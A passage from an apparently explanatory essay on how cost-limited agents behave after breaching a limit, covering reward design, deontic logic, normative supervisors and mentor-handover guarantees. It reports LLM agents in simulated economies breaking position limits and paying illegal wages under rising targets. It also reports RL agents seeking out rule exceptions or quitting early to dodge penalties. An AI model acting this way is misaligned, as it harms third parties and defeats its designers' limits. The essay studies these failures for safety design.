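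The penalty $\Lambda$ in Rate and Dual comes from a chance limit. $\Lambda$ rises when more than 5% of training episodes at a given spending limit exceed that limit, and falls when fewer do. Its maximum is 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual. Lamb and colleagues note that this part of the score is "indifferent between a marginal and a gross overspend", and they added the second term in Dual to distinguish the two.

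### Success and compliance

Agents that were told their budget still often failed to complete tasks within it. With a limit of 36 steps in AppWorld, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within the limit before training, and the smaller one solved 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded the limit. The better budget-dependent rewards improved both success within the limit and compliance, the share of episodes that end within it.

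Some of the improvement came from agents doing more in each step. With a limit of 10 steps, the larger agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step regardless of the limit.

Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance but solved fewer tasks within the limit than Gate. Under Gate-Neg, giving up before the limit scores 0 and going over scores −1, so an agent that is unlikely to finish within the limit does better by quitting. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same incentive in a system that controls how long a model reasons. That system's reward also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused, so quitting early does not avoid a penalty.

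None of the rewards produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues recommend a hard cutoff wherever a limit is strict.

Most of these comparisons use a single training run for each reward and setting. Lamb and colleagues trained with two of the rewards, Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate, twice more each, using the larger model with step limits in AppWorld. At middling limits, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by around ten percentage points and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few. Sigmoid-Gate stayed ahead at tight and middling limits. Averaging the gaps over eight settings (two model sizes and four kinds of budget) smooths out some of this variation, but a difference as small as that between Dual at 2.92 and Gate at 3.33 is weak evidence that one reward is better.

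### Small overruns under two flat rewards

For AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues averaged the overrun across only the episodes that exceeded the limit. Gate and Gate-Neg generally had relatively small overruns, though neither penalizes a larger overrun more than a smaller one. Gate-Neg's agents also exceeded the limit less often, so their excess cost, which combines the size and frequency of overruns, should be low.

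The cap on episode length keeps some overruns small regardless of the reward. The larger model had at most 40 turns in AppWorld, so it could exceed a limit of 29 steps by at most 11 steps, or 38%, but a limit of 10 by as many as 30, or 300%. The cap is the same for every reward, so it can't by itself explain why Gate's overruns were smaller than others at the same limit. But it narrows the differences between rewards when the limit is generous.

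Small overruns could also be near misses. Suppose an agent with a limit of 10 steps plans to use all 10, but one of its calls fails and it needs an 11th. Its 10% overrun reflects how it planned before the breach, not how it reacted afterwards. Gate encourages such plans because it rewards only successes within the limit. Under Linear-Mag, an agent that solves the task in 15 steps with the same limit still scores 0.75, so it may plan to overspend from the start. That would also help explain Linear-Mag's gap of 14.01 points, since the measure counts every success over the limit as a failure.

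### What group-relative training teaches after the limit

Lamb and colleagues suggest that training itself discourages further spending after the limit has been passed. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, runs eight episodes of the same task with the same limit and compares each score with the group's average. It then raises the probability of every token in the episodes that scored above average and lowers it for every token in those that scored below.

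Suppose that under Gate, one episode solves the task within the limit and scores 1, while the other seven go over and score 0. The average score is 0.125, so the successful episode has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. The algorithm applies this −0.125 to every token of an overspent episode, including those the agent generated after the breach, so training seems to teach the agent not to continue once it has gone over.

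But these updates cancel on average if the score no longer depends on what the agent does. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, derives the general result. If the advantage $A$ is the same for every action $a$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ might choose in state $s$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

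because the probabilities always add up to 1.

For example, suppose an agent that is over its limit stops 30% of the time and carries on 70% of the time, and both choices have an advantage of −0.125. Each time it stops, the update pushes it towards carrying on with a strength proportional to 0.7, and each time it carries on, the update pushes it towards stopping with a strength proportional to 0.3. Weighted by how often each choice occurs, the pushes are proportional to $0.3 \times 0.7$ and $0.7 \times 0.3$, so they cancel on average. Individual updates still add noise but don't consistently favour stopping.

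The training departs from this calculation in two ways. For the larger model, the algorithm goes through each batch twice and limits how far the probabilities can move. It also discards some segments with negative advantages, so that such segments make up at most a quarter of the batch. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their own gradient calculation may not hold exactly with this filter. Either change could leave a net push after the breach, but not necessarily towards stopping.

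The comparison with Trunc is the main evidence for the paper's explanation. Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the limit, but Gate also trains on the tokens after the limit is broken. Gate's average gap was 4.23 points smaller than Trunc's. If the later tokens contribute nothing on average, the two rewards should produce almost the same behaviour. The difference might come from run-to-run variation or from the filter, since Gate's longer episodes fill more of the quarter of the batch reserved for negative segments. Either way, the comparison concerns success within the limit, so it doesn't show that Gate's agents learned to stop sooner after a breach.

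Training can still indirectly affect how an agent behaves after it exceeds the limit, through habits learned before that point. Under Gate, the agent's earlier choices change its score, so it learns to combine calls and finish promptly as its budget shrinks.

Penalties that grow with the overrun can still give the agent something to learn from after it breaks the limit. If all eight episodes in a group fail and exceed the limit by different amounts, Gate scores them all 0 and Gate-Neg scores them all −1, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Linear-Mag gives the shorter episodes higher scores, unless all of them have reached twice the limit. Lamb and colleagues point out that such groups can occur early in training, when tight limits are hardest to meet.

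### No reward left to pursue

A better explanation for the small overruns is that Gate and Gate-Neg remove the reward for solving the task once the agent exceeds its limit. Suppose an agent with a limit of 10 steps can either give up now and end at 12, or continue to 15 with some chance of solving the task.

| Reward | Chance of success that makes continuing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Gate and Gate-Neg | None, because both options score the same |
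| Rate and Exp-Mag | Any chance above zero |
| Sigmoid | Above 13% |
| Linear-Mag, Dual and Linear-Cost | Above 15% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Above 26% |

Most of the growing penalties therefore give this agent more reason to keep spending than Gate does. Under Linear-Mag, three more steps add a penalty of 0.15, while success earns a reward of 1. Past 20 steps, the Linear-Mag, Dual and Linear-Cost penalties stop growing but success is still rewarded, so any chance of success gives the agent a reason to continue. The jump in Dual's penalty doesn't discourage further spending because the agent has already incurred it.

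Rate therefore resembles the courier's one-off constant, which left later rewards in place, while Gate and Gate-Neg produce a tie. A tie allows both small and large overruns, so something else has to make the agent stop.

### When stopping is cheap

The finding about Gate and Gate-Neg comes from AppWorld, where the agent can end an episode with a single command that takes one step. An agent that has learned to finish near its limit can therefore keep its overrun small by issuing that command only a little late. BabyAI has no such command, and an episode ends only when the agent completes its mission or reaches 50 turns. An agent with a limit of 5 turns that never completes its mission will therefore go over by 45.

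*BAGEN* (2026) shows that stopping early can save a lot of computation, but that models are slow to predict failure. Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded episodes from five language models and asked each model at every turn whether it could still finish. In episodes that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ending an episode as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed episodes, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

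This optimism matters most for rewards that still give credit for success after a breach. An agent trained with Linear-Mag would keep going if it believed its chance of success was 50%, even if the true chance was 5%. Under Gate, a wrong estimate doesn't change the score for continuing or stopping, and the budget message clearly shows that the agent has gone over its limit. The agent is also instructed to stay strictly within that limit. Lamb and colleagues didn't test the instructions separately from the rewards, so some of the restraint after a breach may come from the instructions.

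The test proposed earlier for simulated robots, which changes only the budget an agent sees, would also work here. If agents finished no sooner when edited messages showed them as over the limit, the small overruns would more likely come from planning than from a reaction to the breach.

### When other people bear the cost

The results are weaker evidence about agents whose costs are harms to other people. Under a step limit, every further step adds 1 to the total, so an AppWorld agent that is over its limit can only choose between stopping and taking more steps, whereas the courier can also choose a careful route over a rough one. Whether a language-model agent would choose the less harmful way to continue is a separate question from whether it would stop. Token limits are slightly closer to the courier's case because an agent can use fewer tokens by writing less, but writing more harms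 nobody.

Suppose the courier's operator used Gate and cancelled the whole day's reward once damage passed 10 units. After a breach, careful and rough deliveries would earn the same reward. If the courier could end its day without a penalty, it might do so and cause no more damage. If it had to keep delivering, only habit could protect the parcels, and a habit of finishing quickly could make the damage worse.

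Stopping can also be harmful in itself. Lin and colleagues distinguish the computation a model uses from the money, time and stock it commits through its actions. In their simulated warehouse, buying stock fills storage space, and borrowed money must be repaid later. An agent that stopped halfway would still leave someone with the debt and the stock, whereas ending an AppWorld episode has no such consequences.

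### Rule-breaking in simulated economies

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, studied limits that protect other people, but they didn't measure the size of the breaches. They gave eight language models jobs in simulated economies lasting 30 periods. The agents remembered earlier periods, and their performance targets rose every ten periods, except in a matched control group, where the targets stayed the same. In one task, the agent managed a fund that could hold only a certain share of its money in any one high-risk asset. In another, it set wages and had to pay at least the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month.

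| Average violation rate | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with a position limit | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Minimum wage | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Control group, both tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the fund task, the violations began once the target was too high for any lawful trade to reach. In the wage task, they began in the last ten periods, when the target wage was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum. Three of the eight models never paid an illegal wage, while Qwen3-Max paid one in every decision it carried out during that phase. The control agents didn't break either rule, so these targets caused the violations.

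The steady rate in the fund task has a simpler explanation than indifference after a first breach. The agents could not lawfully reach the target in any of the last 20 periods, so they faced the same conflict at each decision. They also had no cumulative limit, so an agent that paid an illegal wage in one period could still comply fully in the next by paying a legal one.

The violation rate is the share of executed actions that break the rule, leaving out cases where the agent doesn't act. A wage of 2,319 yuan counts the same as one of 1,000, so the rate can't show whether the agents tried to keep their violations small. Ling and colleagues' software records the exact wage in each decision, and comparing those wages with the target would show whether the size of the harm still affected the agents' choices. An agent that paid 1,500 yuan when its target required only a cut to 2,200 would be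 going much further below the minimum than it needed to. Lowering the target again after the first violations would show whether the agents returned to the legal minimum once they could meet the target lawfully.

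## Telling an agent what to do after a breach

An instruction to keep the day's damage at or below 10 units gives the courier no guidance once it has caused 12, so its designer has to add another instruction for that case. People often give instructions in such pairs ("don't be late, but if you are, call"). Logicians and programmers have found these pairs surprisingly hard to express as formal rules.

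### Contrary-to-duty obligations

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when someone has broken another obligation, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise. Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, was one of the first philosophers to study the problem. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, writes $O(p)$ for "it ought to be that $p$", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his example in this notation:

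- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: $O(g)$.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(g \to t)$.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg g \to O(\neg t)$.
- He doesn't go: $\neg g$.

All four sentences could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so the four sentences come out inconsistent. Allowing such contradictions doesn't help much, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, a single conflict would then make everything both obligatory and forbidden.

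Another repair is to put the whole third sentence under the "ought", as $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$. This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from the first one. In this logic, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal situation. Jones goes in every ideal situation, so any statement beginning "if Jones doesn't go" is trivially true there. In the same way, the courier's obligation to stay within its limit implies both that it ought to drive carefully if it goes over and that it ought to drive roughly if it goes over. The logic therefore reproduces post-breach indifference, because the rule favours neither way of driving once the courier has broken the limit.

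The rule "If you cause damage, cause little" has a further problem, which James Forrester illustrated in 1984 with the rule that a murderer ought to murder gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in standard deontic logic anything an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so a murderer would be obliged to murder. Similarly, an agent obliged to cause little damage would be obliged to cause some. A designer can avoid this by asking for as little further damage as possible, which allows for none.

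Carmo and Jones proposed a more promising solution in 2002, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. They separate what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen given the facts that nobody can now change. Ideally the courier stays within 10 units, but once it has gone over, that can't be undone and a different obligation applies. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the two obligations apply at different times. Both readings lead to the same design for a robot that tracks its remaining budget, with one instruction for a budget of zero or more and another for a negative budget.

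### Separate penalties for separate rules

Engineers often write rules for robots in temporal logic, using formulas such as "the total never exceeds 10" that a whole run either satisfies or doesn't. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni showed in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that joining a primary rule and its contrary-to-duty rule into one formula makes the second rule redundant. If the courier must never exceed 10 units and must also drive carefully whenever it is over 10, days that end at 12 and 62 units both fail because they break the first rule.

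Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solve this by giving each rule its own penalty. In their test, a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. One rule forbids entering areas with bandits, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the merchant to give up its goods instead of fighting if bandits attack, with a penalty of 120. When the only way forward led through a dangerous area, the trained merchant entered it and gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although going through it would have let it gather more.

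This worked because the program resets its record of the rule after each violation. Without the reset, the rule "never enter a dangerous area" would have stayed broken for the rest of the run, and the merchant would have received the same penalty whether or not it entered another one. Neufeld and colleagues note that the merchant would have ignored the rule at the second area.

They also explain why they penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. In a small example, the merchant receives a reward of $r$ for every step on which it doesn't break a rule against taking wood. It obeys the rule only if $r$ is above about 103. But if $r$ is above about 60, it does even better by staying among the bandits and collecting $r$ again and again, so no value of $r$ works. A courier that earned a reward for every harmless step after a breach could have the same reason to dawdle.

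The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a 2025 follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, instead treats each rule as a separate objective, partly because hand-tuned penalties made it hard to enforce rules in order of importance.

### Ranking violations above reward

Alcaraz puts violations strictly ahead of reward. His agent, named π-NoCCHIO after Pinocchio, learns two values for each action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected future reward, and $Q_V(s,a)$ is minus the expected number of future violations. The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the most reward:

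$$A_V = \arg\max_{a} Q_V(s,a), \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A_V} Q_R(s,a).$$

In one example, a self-driving taxi is about to collect a passenger in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping illegally on the road has an expected reward of 100. Driving to a nearby parking spot has an expected reward of 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h. Stopping on the road and speeding each involve one violation, so the agent discards both options and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. If every available action involves a violation, the agent still chooses the least bad one, whereas a solver that requires compliance would find no solution.

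Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty from the reward because, if rewards have no upper bound, a large enough reward could always make a violation worthwhile. This argument is strongest when the designer doesn't know what the agent might be offered. The courier's possible gain is known, so any penalty above the earlier threshold of 0.2 per unit is enough.

Ranking violations first doesn't make the courier careful unless the violation value reflects the amount of damage. π-NoCCHIO normally counts one violation for each rule broken at each step. If the rule is "the running total must not exceed 10", a courier at 12 units breaks it on all ten remaining deliveries, whichever route it takes. $Q_V$ is then −10 for every plan, so all plans tie on the first comparison and the courier takes the rough route every time for the reward. If $Q_V$ instead counts units of further damage, the careful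 plan scores 0 and the rough plan −50. Alcaraz suggests giving more important rules larger weights, but a fixed weight for each rule wouldn't break this tie.

The same problem can affect a separate program that checks a trained agent's actions. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes one for a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. The supervisor removes every move that would break a rule, and the trained agent picks from the rest. Sometimes no legal move remains, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two edible ghosts. The supervisor then gives each move a "lesser evil" score, the number of rules the move follows minus the number it breaks, and lets the agent choose among the moves with the highest score.

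This score counts broken rules, not harm, so routes that crushed one parcel and fifty parcels would score the same if both broke the same rule. The designer can add a contrary-to-duty rule to separate some of these cases. *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies* (Neufeld et al., 2022) adds the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one recorded position where every move risked eating a ghost, moving broke both this rule and the ban on eating ghosts, while stopping broke only the ban, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

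Alcaraz points out that the supervisor checks only the next move. It can approve a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable, and the underlying agent has never learned to predict violations. π-NoCCHIO's $Q_V$ also covers future violations, so π-NoCCHIO can accept a small violation now to avoid several later.

Minimum-violation planning applies a similar idea to whole plans. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a plan that satisfies the most important rules when a robot cannot satisfy all of them. For example, a car may have to leave its lane briefly to get past an obstacle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks the rules by priority and also measures how badly a plan violates each one. A planner with such a measure could distinguish an overrun of 2 units from one of 52.

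### Four instructions for the courier

Suppose the courier has caused 12 units of damage and has ten deliveries left. A careful delivery still earns 1 and causes no damage, and a rough one still earns 2 and causes 5 units. Its designer could give it any of the following instructions for the rest of the day.

| Instruction after the breach | Best plan | Reward | Added damage | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
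| Minimise further damage, then maximise reward | All careful | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Lose 0.5 per unit of further damage | All careful | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Cause at most 10 more units | Two rough, eight careful | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Stop, or hand over to someone else | No deliveries, or whatever the other driver decides | 0 if it stops | 0 if it can park safely | 12 if it can park safely |

The first two instructions lead to the same plan here only because the careful route is safe. If each careful delivery had a 1% chance of causing one unit of damage, an agent that minimises damage first would skip all ten, as the courier did earlier under an ever-rising multiplier. Skipping would also score better under RESPO's harm-minimising objective once a violation was certain. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of damage, each careful delivery earns 1 and loses an expected 0.005, so the courier keeps working.

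Ranking rules strictly above winning can make an agent lose far more often, as Neufeld et al. found with Pac-Man. Under the ordinary rule against eating ghosts, the agent won about 91% of its games. When they also made it avoid the pellets that make ghosts edible, it won only 13.9%. When they extended the forbidden area to whole regions of the maze, which contained food it needed to win, it lost every game. The supervisor enforced the rules as written, so the trained agent's preference for winning didn't affect which moves were legal.

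Alcaraz offers a looser version of the ranking, in which the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a tolerance $\delta$ of the fewest. If the courier counts units of damage and has a tolerance of 0.05, it accepts the 0.01 expected units from a careful delivery but rejects the 5 units from a rough one. However, the tolerance applies to each choice separately, so with a tolerance of 5, the courier could take ten rough routes and cause 50 units of damage. The tolerance therefore has to be small compared with the harm that the designer would accept over the whole day.

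A price has the opposite weakness, because the courier can treat it as a fee. If a customer offers 5 for a rush delivery by the rough route, the courier earns 4 more than on the careful route and loses only 2.5 in penalties, so it takes the offer. The owners of the crushed parcels receive none of that penalty. The extra 4 justifies the 5 units of damage if 0.5 accurately reflects how bad each unit is, including for the parcels' owners, but the designer used a limit because nobody knew the right price. A penalty that grows with the overrun, as some earlier methods use, makes large amounts of damage more expensive, though the designer still has to choose how fast it grows.

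### Second limits and the incentive to breach

A second limit lets the courier keep some of the flexibility it had under the first. This can make sense when the overrun was accidental or the work can't continue without further damage. But if a breach automatically brings a new allowance, the courier may gain by causing one. A courier starting ten deliveries with a limit of 10 units of damage can take two rough routes within the limit and earn 12. If the only consequence of going over the limit is a new allowance of 10 units, it can take a third rough route to break the first limit, then use the new allowance for two more. It earns 15 and causes 25 units of damage. Automatically renewing the allowance after the next breach would repeat the incentive.

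Neufeld et al. tested two such permissions in Pac-Man. In the "all-or-nothing" version, eating one ghost frees Pac-Man from the rule for the rest of the game. In the "switch" version, Pac-Man may then eat only a ghost of the same colour as the one it just ate.

| 1,000 games under each rule | Violations | Ghosts eaten | Ghosts eaten with permission after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 | 42 |
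| Switch | 57 | 68 | 11 |

Breaches were about equally common, but after a breach Pac-Man ate far fewer further ghosts under the narrower permission. Neufeld et al. also report that violations were more frequent than under the ordinary rule. They suggest that the points Pac-Man earned for eating ghosts after a first violation taught it to get into positions where it couldn't avoid eating one. The evidence for this is weak, because the same kind of agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the ordinary rule, and a difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance.

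Alcaraz's taxi is a clearer example of an agent seeking out an exception. One of its rules allows speeding in the evening when it has a passenger. In a version of the task with no penalty for waiting before the pickup, the taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed without breaking any rules. A courier could similarly learn to go over its limit if damage were penalized less after that point.

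A penalty for the breach itself can remove the incentive to break the first limit. The fresh courier gains 3 from the single renewal in the example, so any one-off penalty above 3 makes it stay within that limit. A courier that breaches by accident still has a new limit to respect. The designer could also require a person to approve the new allowance after checking what went wrong. Neither safeguard covers what the courier should do if it breaks the second limit, so that case needs another instruction, such as a penalty for all further damage.

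### Stopping or handing over

Stopping prevents further rough driving, but a van left standing in the road can still cause harm. Similarly, in Pac-Man, when the supervisor blocked the agent's preferred direction, the agent's next choice was sometimes to stay where it was, and it could stay stuck until a ghost ate it.

A better instruction is therefore to reach a safe state and then stop. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* describes a version of this for vehicles. When no plan satisfies all the rules, the planner proposes the least bad one, which a remote operator or an automatic checker must approve. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This approach depends on a manoeuvre designed in advance and on someone being able to respond in time.

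*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves guarantees for an agent that hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as $-L$. At each step, the agent predicts the weighted average of its future rewards under its best plan. A mentor chooses the next action if this average is −1 or less, rather than when a cost limit is broken.

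If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ at every step from now on, its predicted value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p .$$

It therefore yields whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

New kinds of events can raise $p$ to this level. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones where rewards collapse after some particular event. Experience can't rule these out until the event happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough $L$, the agent itself never causes an event that a short program can detect unless a mentor has already caused it. If such an event occurs, the agent immediately yields.

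"Total damage has just passed 10" is an event of this kind, so in principle the guarantee could cover the courier's breach. But the mentor takes over for only one step at a time, and the agent resumes control when its predicted value recovers. If rewards never become negative, the expected number of these safety handovers is finite, however long the agent runs. The courier could therefore eventually return to maximising reward while still over its limit. An operator who wants a breach to end the courier's authority would need a separate rule that keeps the mentor in charge until someone gives control back to the courier.

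The guarantee also assumes that the mentors are safe, and the ideal agent cannot be computed exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines when an approximate version would make the same handover decisions as the ideal agent. An error of $b$ in its probabilities can change the predicted value by up to $(L+1)b$. With $L = 999$, an error of 0.001 can shift the value by 1, enough to turn a prediction of −1.5 into −0.5 and prevent a handover. The paper also notes that safety-critical histories may be rare in training, so an agent's predictions could be least accurate when it most needs to hand over.
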